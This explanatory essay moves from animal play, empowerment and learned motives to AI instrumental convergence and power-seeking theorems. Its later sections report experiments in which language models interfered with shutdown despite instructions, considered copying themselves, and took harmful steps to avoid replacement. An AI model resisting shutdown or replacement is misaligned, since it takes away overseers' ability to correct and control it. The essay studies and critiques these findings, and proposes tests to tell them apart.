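A learned means has no obvious reason to rebound like this after deprivation. A cat that has learned to value the whir of the can opener does not value the sound more because it hasn't heard it since breakfast, though the cat may be hungrier. But a rat kept alone goes without touch and company as well as play, and may be making up for those. Learned wants can also rebound, as when people crave cigarettes after a few hours without one. The rebound suggests that play is a need for the rat, but the evidence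 that the need is innate comes mainly from the isolation experiment.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* reports that rats with little experience of play reacted as positively to tickling by a person as other rats did. But being tickled takes little skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether rats need practice to wrestle well with a partner.

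### Circuits for play

In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) looked for the urge to play in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region. They tickled young rats and let them chase an experimenter's hand, and the rats made the high-pitched calls that usually go with enjoyment. After an injection silenced the region, four rats called less when tickled and played the chasing game less.

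Gloveli and colleagues also recorded from 85 neurons in five rats. Tickling involves strong touch and little movement, while chasing a hand involves a lot of movement and no touch, so a neuron that responds strongly to both is unlikely to be tracking touch or movement. Most such neurons were in the lateral columns of the region, and they became less active when the rats were in anxiety-inducing conditions, which also suppress play. Switching off these columns with light disrupted both play and the response to tickling.

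The silencing experiments are weaker evidence of a drive than they first appear. The periaqueductal grey also helps to control calls, attack and escape, and silencing it with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, changed how the rats moved. A rat that can't call or lunge normally may play less without wanting to play any less. The recordings help with this problem because they come from rats that were playing freely.

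In *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, Siviy and Panksepp damaged two areas of the thalamus and found 33% fewer pins after one kind of damage and 73% fewer after the other. This drop alone doesn't show that the rats had lost interest in play, because rats without a cortex also pinned each other much less while playing about as much as ever. More recently, *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior* reports that a connection between two regions of the brain's reward circuits controls play in young rats, by different mechanisms in males and females.

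### Can an animal learn that play is good practice?

According to Burghardt, Karl Groos argued in 1898 that young animals play to perfect the instincts they will need as adults. If Groos was right, it is very hard to see how an animal could have learned to play for that reason. Suppose a rat wrestles at 30 days old and has its first serious fight at 90. With a discount factor of 0.9, winning that fight would be worth less than 0.2% of its full value at the time of the wrestling, even if each learning step lasted a whole day. The rat also takes thousands of other actions between the wrestling and the fight, and any of them might have led to the win. And it has only one childhood, so it can't find out how it would have fought if it had played less.

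Play could have earlier benefits, such as stronger muscles, but these build up over weeks and are nearly as hard as later benefits for a rat to connect with a particular bout of wrestling. A rat might quickly learn that play brings touch or warmth. Play would then be a learned means to touch or warmth, and we would need to explain the drive for those instead of a drive to play.

The idea that animals learn to play in order to fight better is even less plausible if play doesn't improve fighting. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, tested this on wild meerkats in the Kalahari. Fighting ability matters greatly to meerkats because those that win the dominant position in a group do most of the breeding. Yet play-fighting did not make young meerkats better at fighting later. Those that won dominance had played no more often, and no more successfully,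 than the litter-mates they defeated.

Sharpe also tested whether play helps meerkats get on with one another. In Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007), she describes following 45 pups from eight litters and painting coloured rings on their tails, because the tails were the only parts that reliably stuck out of a scrum. A pup called Mimi played twice as often as her sister Elf but attacked her litter-mates just as much. Regular playmates were no more likely to leave home together. Play did cost the meerkats energy, and they played less when they had less to eat. (A drive can respond to price, so this doesn't make play a means to something else.)

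Sharpe goes further than her evidence when she concludes that play can't provide these benefits and that no mammal is likely to use it for them. Every pup played, so if a modest amount of play is enough to train a fighter, comparing pups that played more with pups that played less would not reveal the benefit. She explains in the magazine that nobody has stopped young mammals from playing without disrupting their lives in other ways.

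Studies of other species have had different results. *Early play may predict later dominance relationships in yellow-bellied marmots (Marmota flaviventris)* (Blumstein, Chung and Smith, 2013) reports strong evidence that social play early in life is practice for dominance later. Domestic pigs that have play-fought more tend to win more staged contests if they are female and fewer if they are male. *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression* found that pigs with many play-fighting partners had fewer skin wounds after one staged contest, but most of its other measures of play had no clear association with injuries. Differences in species, sex, age or how researchers recorded play might explain the disagreement.

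Sharpe guesses that play promotes the growth of the cerebral cortex. Some evidence suggests that play affects the brain. The 2023 review *Play fighting and the development of the social brain* reports that rats deprived of normal play when young have social and cognitive problems as adults, as well as changes in the prefrontal cortex. The problems may be small, since *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour* describes the effects of play deprivation in its rats as modest. Wild rats play in much the same way as laboratory rats but don't show the same changes in the medial prefrontal cortex, which makes it less likely that play evolved in rats to produce those changes.

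Biologists may therefore be wrong about what play is for and still be right that it is innate. The isolated rats played whether or not it would ever benefit them. A rat would also find it at least as hard to learn that play benefits its prefrontal cortex as to learn that play improves its fighting.

### Empowerment as a general drive

Cannell accepts that no animal learns from experience that play will benefit it in adulthood. He thinks fun emerges from two very general drives, one for information and one for keeping options open, which researchers call empowerment. He thinks a separate drive to play is mostly unnecessary.

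Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, define the empowerment of a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), taken over all the ways of choosing an action.

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows, or what the agent observes of it. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reduces the uncertainty about what comes next:

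I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Empowerment is high when the agent could bring about many results and can rely on getting the one it chooses. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose a cat on a tiled floor can stay where it is or move one tile in any of four directions.

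| Cat's position | Tiles within one action | Empowerment | Tiles within two actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Pinned by the dog | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

If the floor were so slippery that the cat slid in a random direction whatever it did, its empowerment would also be zero, although it might end up anywhere.

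Empowerment is less useful over long horizons. On a floor of 10 by 10 tiles, 18 actions are enough to get from any tile to any other, so every tile has an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Schneider and colleagues found that empowerment was also nearly uniform at 32 steps in their own simulated grid. To address this, they add up empowerment over many horizons, giving longer ones less weight. They report that agents first trained to maximise this total then learned new tasks faster, which supports the idea that a general drive can prepare an agent for goals it doesn't yet have.

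The definition of empowerment supports Cannell's account of play less well, because it takes the best choice among all the actions the body allows, whether or not the agent has learned to use them. Practice therefore can't increase empowerment. Schneider and colleagues say that in a standard reinforcement-learning problem an agent can become more empowered only by moving to a better state. Cannell has a looser version in mind, in which the animal estimates its options from the actions it is already likely to take. Learning to pounce would increase empowerment in that sense. But an animal that pounced to become more empowered would need some indication that pouncing now leads to better pouncing later.

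### The Byrnes–Cannell dispute

Cannell illustrates his view with his young dog and cat, who have learned several games together. In the main one, the dog tries to tackle the cat and hold it down while the cat runs for safety. At first the cat attacked about as often as the dog did, but it learned that it nearly always lost at wrestling, and it now attacks mainly from places where it can escape. Cannell explains this by empowerment. A pinned cat has almost no options, so the cat learns to avoid being pinned, and when it sees the dog across the room it prefers routes that leave several ways out. This explanation needs only one general drive, whereas the alternative seems to need a separate drive for every kind of trap.

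Byrnes replies that this explains how the cat behaves during the game, but not why it plays. Two resting animals with nothing to compete for could ignore each other. He adds that an animal with a drive for empowerment will do what it has come to believe is empowering, which may not be what actually empowers it. Young animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight, so it is hard to say where they would get the belief that play-fighting is empowering.

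The cat's record strengthens this reply. If the cat mainly wanted to keep its options open, losing nearly every wrestling match should have taught it to stop playing. Curiosity about the dog might bring it back for a while, but less and less as the dog became predictable. Young rats with an intact cortex pose a similar problem for Cannell. They get pinned about twice as often as rats without a cortex, although they could presumably use the same adult defences. Pellis and colleagues suggest that the cortex holds these defences back, which prolongs contact between the players. An animal that wanted control over the next few seconds would use the defences.

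The two also disagree about practice. Byrnes gives the example that newborn bats flap and newborn humans don't. Cannell points to the difference between bat and human arms, and says that babies do the equivalent by flailing theirs. He allows that bats may also have some inherited tendency to flap, which the general drive then improves.

Neither of them offered observations of bats raised alone. Seeing such bats flap would rule out imitation but wouldn't settle their dispute, since both expect a lone bat to flap. It would be more useful to compare young animals that have similar limbs but use them differently as adults. If each kind practised its own adult movements before either could benefit from them, body shape couldn't explain the difference. Someone could also give a simulated bat only an empowerment reward and see how much it flaps.

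Cannell and Byrnes both think play is partly innate. Cannell says that some of the skill in play-fighting is instinctive, and he admits that empowerment doesn't explain why the cat keeps its claws in and the dog doesn't bite hard. He compares this restraint to empathy. Byrnes agrees that animals learn much of how to play, but points to inherited signals such as the "play bow" that dogs use to invite a game. They disagree about whether the innate part is only a general interest in information and control or includes a specific urge to wrestle. For rats, the evidence favours a specific urge, because play-fighting appears after isolation, grows with deprivation and survives the loss of the cortex. There is much less evidence of this kind for the kitten's interest in string.

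### Children who make things harder

Children's play is harder to explain as an efficient way of getting something. The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz gave four- and five-year-olds simple tasks that involved fetching or searching for things. The children took the easy way when they just needed the object, but went to unnecessary trouble when the task was a game. They evidently knew the efficient way, so inability can't explain the extra effort.

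A child who plays at fetching a sticker therefore wants more than the sticker, and an adult who handed it over would spoil the game. Chu and Schulz suggest that inventing problems may help children learn in the long run. That benefit could lead evolution to favour the habit even if the child didn't know about it. But four-year-olds have had years of praise and company during games, so the experiment can't show that their taste for needless difficulty is innate.

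### Whether artificial agents play

Some programs also invent problems for themselves. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes agents rewarded for what they discover, such as those that seek surprise, from agents rewarded for mastering goals they set themselves. It calls the second kind "autotelic", the word Burghardt uses for behaviour done for its own sake. Each goal has a compact description, such as a position for a block, and a function that measures how close the agent has come to it. The agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, rewards itself for success and picks another.

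Such an agent easily meets some of Burghardt's criteria. It repeats its attempts in varying forms, nobody tells it which goal to choose, and moving the block may serve no other purpose. Other criteria fit it poorly. Burghardt requires play to differ from a serious version of the same behaviour, as a rat's nuzzle at the nape differs from a bite on the rump. An agent with no task except its own goals has no serious behaviour for its play to differ from. It is also never hungry or in danger, so it can't show animals' tendency to play when their other needs are met.

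An agent rewarded only for empowerment looks even less playful. If it can wait, its best policy on the tiled floor is to walk to a tile with plenty of options and stay there.

The simulated animals that Singh and colleagues rewarded for opening empty boxes had a competing need because they could go hungry. But they opened the boxes while hungry, and the extra reward applied only then, which is nearly the reverse of Burghardt's requirement. A more convincing case would be a robot that had real work to do and a battery to keep charged, and that performed odd, incomplete versions of its work when the work was done and the battery was full. If it kept doing this after its designers had ruled out any benefit to the work, they could look for the reason in its reward function, which they could not do with an animal.

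## Classifying survival and resource seeking in AI systems

A robot with a task gets less of it done if its battery runs flat or someone switches it off, so it has a reason to protect itself even if its designers never rewarded it for surviving. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about a chess-playing robot in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot that is off plays no more chess, so almost any action that lets someone turn it off works against its goal. It would also seek more space, time, energy and matter, because it could use them to play more or better chess. Omohundro thinks the same holds for nearly any goal, however engineers build the machine.

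### Drives that nobody built in

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The chess robot only has to work out that staying on leads to more chess, which makes survival a learned means to an end (Byrnes's type C). It needs no urge like hunger, though the word "drive" suggests one.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) avoids the word "drive" for instrumental goals. He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have good reason to, since trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.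 His examples include preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and its own presence would help achieve it. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any one copy, provided that another copy with the same goal carries on. Bostrom therefore thinks that keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than keeping the body. However, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The scope of the goal also matters. A robot that only has to fetch a coffee has a reason to survive until it has fetched the coffee, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes, while an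 agent with a broader goal has a reason to survive for much longer.

Acquiring resources helps an agent only if the benefit outweighs the effort and resources spent. An agent may do better to leave resources alone if it lacks efficient technology for gathering or using them, or if competitors got there first. But even an agent with a limited goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent will keep checking forever if doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

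### Surviving without a survival instinct

People often move from "it will need to survive" to "it will have a survival instinct". Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* against that step. He finds that people confuse three things when they talk about curiosity:

- curiosity as something enjoyable that people value for its own sake
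- curiosity as a drive that evolution used to make people behave in useful ways
- the useful behaviour itself, such as noticing a surprise and looking into it until one can explain it.

The same distinctions apply to survival. A person may value being alive, flinch when a truck comes too close, and look both ways before crossing the road. A robot could look both ways without valuing its life or having a flinch reflex. It could reason that it won't be able to fetch the coffee if a truck hits it, and reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks. Soares claims only that an AI's need to protect itself doesn't show that it will have a survival instinct, and still less that it will value its life for its own sake. He doesn't claim that an AI will definitely work like this robot, or that it will have nothing like an instinct.

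One reader of the post said he could accept dying if he knew his death would achieve the things he cares about, but he would still rather not die. So he has an instrumental reason to live, and also a preference for living that would remain if that reason were gone.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further than Soares's post and predicts that a superintelligence would most likely manage without such drives. A good chess player protects pawns when that helps her win, and would probably play worse if she were fond of them. The prediction is plausible for an agent that can foresee the consequences of its actions, but less so for the more limited agents that come before it. Sorg and colleagues' simulated birds, which could plan only a few steps ahead, ate more worms when their designers added rewards for things other than eating.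 Similarly, an engineer might give a robot with poor foresight a fixed aversion to a low battery. Such a system might keep the aversion even after it became capable enough not to need it.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose a program has to choose between stopping, which leads to one final outcome, and carrying on, which lets it pick any of three others. Its reward function is equally likely to rank any of the four outcomes highest. Stopping is optimal only if its outcome ranks highest, so carrying on is optimal with probability 3/4. None of the possible reward functions includes a reward for surviving. When the program carries on, it does so because that is the only way to reach the outcome with the highest reward.

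*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for a large class of simplified environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent always follows an optimal policy. The theorems define "most" by taking any reward function and shuffling which states receive which rewards in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

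One of their corollaries, which covers the small case above, implies that agents maximising their average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any single state they can never leave. Programmers often represent shutdown as such a state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who turns towards a nearby ghost reaches only the "game over" screen, whereas other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's score.

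Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve many different goals:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of (best achievable return − reward in that state), taken over possible reward functions.

The subtraction leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect, and the fraction keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3. Power measures how much reward the agent could get on average across possible goals, while empowerment measures how well it can control what it observes.

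The result about shutdown depends on patience. Let each outcome give its reward on every step for good, with the size of the reward again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let carrying on use up one unrewarded step before the program reaches its chosen outcome. The best of three random rewards averages 3/4, so carrying on is optimal with probability

0.75 × γ.

That is 0.75 for an agent that doesn't discount at all, 0.675 when γ is 0.9 and only 0.375 when γ is 0.5. Below a γ of 2/3, the program is more likely to do best by stopping. (Turner and colleagues do have theorems that hold at every discount factor, but those need the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including its timing.)

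### From most reward functions to actual systems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad bases one of his objections on the fact that nobody picks an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards. Suppose that a program assigns a value of 3 to stopping and values of 2, 1 and 0 to the other outcomes. It will stop. Thorstad argues that it is irrelevant that 18 of the 24 possible assignments would have favoured carrying on, because the program maximises its own values, not a rearrangement of them. The count matters only if training could just as easily have produced one of the other assignments.

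Designers try to prevent agents from carrying on after a stop order. If they make compliance the highest-ranked outcome 95% of the time, carrying on is optimal 5% of the time, however many other outcomes there are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones, but they reply that designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't establish.

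Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how someone describes the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the small case, nine such states would give shutting down nine possible outcomes against three for carrying on, so the same reasoning would favour Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4. If the theorem predicts real behaviour, engineers could remove the problem by telling agents about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that the nine states are much alike and treat them as one, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer.

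It is a good objection to the number 3/4, but it is weaker against Omohundro's chess robot argument, which doesn't involve counting. Omohundro starts from a particular goal and reasons that, because the robot can't pursue it while it is off, the robot has a reason to stay on.

Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Suppose a program assigns a value of 1 to finishing a task and −5 to ignoring a stop order. Surviving would help it finish, but ignoring the order and finishing would total −4, so it stops. Even if an agent would seek some power, it takes a further argument to show that it would seek enough to disempower humanity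 permanently, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for this fall short.

His evidence about language models is weaker. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It declined and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model that has learned from human writing could write a good answer to a question about its conduct whatever guides its actions.

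In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, and asks which choices she would tend to make. He finds that she would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected. She would also tend to prefer choices that give her more options later. This can conflict with leaving less to chance, because an early choice that opens up many later ones features in more of her possible plans but also makes the future less predictable. Which effect is stronger in a particular decision "strikes me as a pretty difficult question", Gallow writes.

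His model treats Sia's satisfaction with one possible world as unrelated to her satisfaction with any other. But a real agent that likes one world usually likes similar ones. An agent that wants paperclips, for instance, wants them in nearly every world, and steel is useful in most of those. Modeling desires as random may therefore understate how often the same resources are useful.

Another objection to the theorems is that trained systems don't follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They also say they don't yet understand when power-seeking would come at other agents' expense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites later work that extends the results to some less-than-optimal policies and to agents that learn goals of their own. These extensions help answer the objection about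 optimality, but they don't address Thorstad's first objection, which was about which goals training is likely to produce.

### Where a survival motive could come from

Animals have survival instincts because those without them left fewer descendants. Engineers don't select AI systems that way. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* points out that training keeps whatever settings improve task performance, and that no part of the process aims at the system's persistence. An essay on the website Human Progress likewise argues that AI systems won't develop instincts for self-preservation unless people let them evolve by natural selection.

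This is a fair argument against a built-in drive to survive, at least for systems trained in the usual way, but it doesn't rule out survival as a means to something else. Burda and colleagues rewarded their agents only for surprise, and the one that played *Breakout* still learned to protect its last life. A program that earns reward by finishing long tasks could similarly learn that stopping early loses the reward. It has no incentive to learn this if its training never offers later reward.

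Language models add a fourth possible origin, imitation of human writing, to the three that Byrnes listed. Before anyone trains such a model to be helpful, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. That text is full of people who fear death and fictional computers that refuse to let their makers switch them off. Given a prompt in which a computer learns it is about to be erased, the model may write what usually comes next in such stories.

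Such a model is imitating a character, and would just as readily imitate one who welcomed the end if the prompt suggested it. It need not get any reward for surviving, have learned that surviving is beneficial, or have worked out that survival serves one of its goals. The tendency is learned relative to this first stage of training, but innate relative to the later stage, in which developers reward helpful answers.

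Soares warns that an AI can be good at predicting how people talk about fear without being afraid. He adds that it might have something like an emotion that is unconnected to what drives its actions. Imitation can still cause harm, because a model that acts out a story about escape while it has access to a company's computers takes real actions on them.

### What the shutdown experiments found

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which several explanations fit equally well. Researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy and told it that nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email saying it faced shutdown because the company no longer shared this aim. The material also showed that it could copy itself elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concluded, "They want to survive like we do."

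When Quanta's writer asked Hinton whether he thought the Claude model had a survival instinct, he replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive. This is Omohundro's argument, and it doesn't support the comparison "like we do", because people want to survive even when they have nothing left to finish. The chatbot's instructions gave it a goal that shutdown would defeat, so copying itself would have served that goal even if it had no wish to live. The email also reads like the opening of a story in which the computer escapes.

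Experimenters can separate these explanations by adapting the tests that psychologists use on rats. The table assumes that the model understands each change and believes it.

| Change to the test | Staying on is a means to the task | The model has a drive to survive | The model is imitating a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will finish the task | Stops resisting | Still resists | Depends on how the story now reads |
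| The task is done, and shutdown will be permanent | Has little reason to resist | Resists | May resist |
| Same facts in flat, technical language | No change | No change | Resists less |
| Instructions clearly put shutdown before the task | Stops, if it wants to follow its instructions | Stops only if the instructions outweigh the drive | Depends on the character |

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes interfered with the shutdown and kept working, and some did so despite instructions to allow it. Palisade suggested that training might be responsible, since developers reward models for solving problems and may unintentionally reward them for getting around obstacles. That would make the behaviour a learned means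 of type B.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, noticed that the models had been told both to complete all the problems and to let the shutdown happen, but not which instruction mattered more. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro focused on finishing the work. When the researchers told the models that allowing shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved, Gemini and the two OpenAI models they tested stopped interfering. The models also complied when the researchers removed the conflict and simply asked them to shut down.

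These results show that those models, in that situation, had no urge to survive strong enough to make them defy a clear instruction. They fit the idea that the models kept running in order to finish the problems. They don't exclude a weak drive, because a clear instruction might outweigh one, just as a large enough penalty outweighs agent 2's built-in reward for the key. To find a weak drive, an experimenter would have to start with a case where surviving requires no sacrifice, with the task finished and no instruction either way, and then gradually increase what the model must give up to survive.

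In Palisade's later experiments, some models, particularly o3 and xAI's Grok 4, still interfered in some runs despite clearer instructions. Palisade concluded that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had found no interference from o3 with their wording, so the wording or setting evidently matters. Models also resisted more when the experimenters told them they would never run again. Palisade offered "survival behaviour" as one possible explanation, and newspapers reported that AI models might be developing a "survival drive".

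A drive to survive would explain why a model resists shutdown more when told it will never run again. Imitation would explain it too, because a permanent end is more dramatic than a restart and human characters resist it harder. The resistance could also be instrumental, since the model might take "never" to mean that nobody will finish its task. A better comparison would tell the model both that it will never run again and that its work is complete.

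In June 2025, Anthropic researchers published experiments that came close to the first test in the table. Models from several companies worked as assistants in a fictional firm and learned that another system was about to replace them. Many took harmful steps to prevent this, some even when the replacement would pursue the same goal. A model that wanted to survive only to pursue that goal should not have objected to such a successor. However, some of the models reasoned as though the successor would not share the goal, despite clear statements that it would, so their behavior can't show whether a shared goal would have mattered to them. They resemble the rats that kept working for sugar water because they had not tasted it since it made them ill.

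A program that keeps requesting more computing time after it has finished its work may have a drive to acquire computing time, or it may be checking its answers. Charging a small fee for each request would help distinguish the two. The checker should stop once another check is worth less than the fee, whereas a program with a built-in reward for computing time should keep paying as long as the fee is less than that reward, even after someone has proved to it that its answers are right.

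Telling a drive from imitation is harder because both can persist after the task is removed. The easiest test is to rewrite the scenario in undramatic language, but a model may recognise the plot anyway. Developers could run a more decisive test, one that psychologists cannot run on people, by removing stories and discussions about machines that resist shutdown from the training text and training a new model on the rest with the same rewards. If the new model solved problems as well as the old one but no longer resisted shutdown, the resistance would have come from the removed text.

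## How a learned means can come to be pursued for itself

Suppose a language model learned in training to avoid shutdown because stopping early reduced its reward, and it still avoids shutdown when it has nothing left to finish. The motive is learned rather than innate, but it no longer seems to be a means to anything. Such cases appear to be common among people, as with a rich man who can't stop saving.

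### Allport's functional autonomy

The personality psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, gave this process its best-known name, functional autonomy. He argued against William McDougall, who traced every adult motive to a few instincts, and Freud, who traced them to sexual drives. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but thought they stop depending on those earlier motives, as a tree stops depending on its seed. For example, a sailor who first went to sea to earn his food becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life.

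Allport's animal evidence is weaker than these stories. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often performed it when full, and rats that had learned a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. Both behaviors could be habits. Willard Olson's study is more interesting. He twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean them. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, yet the rats still made far more cleaning movements than untreated rats did. Allport conceded that the study didn't show whether the scratching was permanent.

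McDougall had already raised an objection to an earlier version of the idea. If practised means turn into drives, the most practised ones should become the strongest drives, but people have no strong drive to get dressed. Allport replied that only skills still being learned become drives. A small child learning to dress will do it for its own sake and lose interest once it is easy. A musician or scientist never finishes learning, so the interest lasts.

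The reply fits the facts, but it is hard to test, because one can call any interest that lasts unfinished and any that fades complete. It also suggests a different explanation, that children have a built-in reward for learning progress like the one designers have given to curious programs. If so, dressing is a means to that reward for as long as the child is improving. The child's interest would have become independent of warmth or praise, but would still depend on the reward for progress.

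In 1942 David McClelland offered another explanation in *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon*. Extinction is the fading of a learned response after its reward stops. On this view, a motive that looks independent may just be slow to fade.

### Stored value and how it fades

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, shows how a means can keep its attraction after its payoff has gone. After each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent corrects its estimate of the value of s:

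V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward on that step, and γ and α are the discount factor and the learning rate, as before. The agent stores the value of a state but not the reason for it, so if V(s) is 1, the agent is drawn to s whether or not the reward that produced that value still exists.

If α is 0.1 and nothing good follows s any more, each visit to s reduces its estimated value by a tenth. An estimate of 1 falls to 0.59 after five visits and to about 0.12 after 20.

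Earlier cues in a chain take longer to lose their value. Suppose the cat still hears the car, the footsteps and the can opener every evening, but dinner never follows. The opener starts to lose its value at once. The footsteps keep theirs longer because they still lead to a sound the cat values, and the car keeps its value longer still because it leads to the footsteps.

| Evenings without dinner | Car | Footsteps | Can opener |
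|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

After 20 evenings, the cat values the car more than four times as much as the can opener, even though the car mattered only because the opener and the food came after it. Someone who first met the cat that week might well conclude that it liked cars.

The values fade only if the cat keeps hearing the sounds and keeps learning. If an engineer switches off a program's learning, a stored value of 1 stays at 1 however often the expected reward fails to come. The value also stays at 1 if the agent never returns to the state. An agent may also stop returning before the value has faded completely. If an alternative is worth 0.3, the agent gives up on the fading state after 12 visits, when its estimate is 0.28, and the estimate stays there. If the alternative is then removed,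 the agent will go back to the state.

A learned behavior can persist because it keeps an animal from finding out that things have changed. In 1953 Richard Solomon and colleagues reported on dogs that had learned to jump a barrier when a signal warned of an electric shock. After the experimenters turned off the shock, many of the dogs went on jumping for hundreds of trials. A dog that always jumps in time never learns that staying put has become safe. It may seem to have an independent motive to jump, but it could still be jumping to avoid a shock it expects.

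### Tokens and money

Tokens can become conditioned reinforcers, as the whir of the can opener did for the cat. In a study published in 1936, John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put tokens into a vending machine that gave them grapes. They then worked to get tokens, even when they had to wait before spending them. Wolfe also gave them tokens of different colours, some for food and some for water, and they generally chose the colour that matched their hunger or thirst. This is close to a devaluation test, and it shows that the tokens were still means, because a chimpanzee that valued tokens for themselves would have had no reason to switch colours when it got thirsty.

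How fast a conditioned reinforcer loses its power depends on how the animal learned it. Rats that have always received food after a click will press a lever for the click alone, but they usually soon stop. In 1957 D. W. Zimmerman made the pressing last much longer by giving food after the signal only some of the time during training, and then giving the signal after only some of the presses.

The formula for stored value doesn't predict this, because with a fixed learning rate each failure removes the same fraction of the value, whatever came before. An animal that tries to judge whether the world has changed would behave more like Zimmerman's rats. If food has always followed the click, one failure is a clear sign of a change. Ten failures in a row are only weak evidence of one if food has followed one click in ten, since that would happen by chance about 35% of the time.

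Money is the obvious human case. Stephen Lea and Paul Webley, in *Money as Tool, Money as Drug* (2006), compared two theories of why people want it. According to the tool theory, people want money only for what they can exchange it for. According to the drug theory, money also acts on other motives without serving their biological functions, much as a drug acts on the brain. Lea and Webley suggested that money draws on human tendencies to trade favours and to play with objects. They thought the tool theory couldn't explain everything, since people resist new coins and notes that buy as much as the old ones, and often consider cash an unsuitable present even though it is more useful than most presents.

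Still, money loses most of its appeal when it stops buying things. During the German hyperinflation of 1923, people hurried to spend their wages before prices rose again. This was a case of outcome devaluation, and it supports the tool theory for most of what people feel about money. Even if the drug theory is right, money has come to serve other drives, including some that may be innate, so it is still not quite an independent goal.

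### Whether the independence is ever complete

To show that a means had become fully independent, researchers would have to remove its original benefit, let the agent keep learning until it had ample evidence of the loss, rule out other benefits, and find that the agent pursued the means as much as before. None of the animal or human cases above meets this standard. Olson's rats come closest to having lost their original reason to scratch, but nobody followed them for long enough, and scratching may have felt good or kept their skin sensitive.

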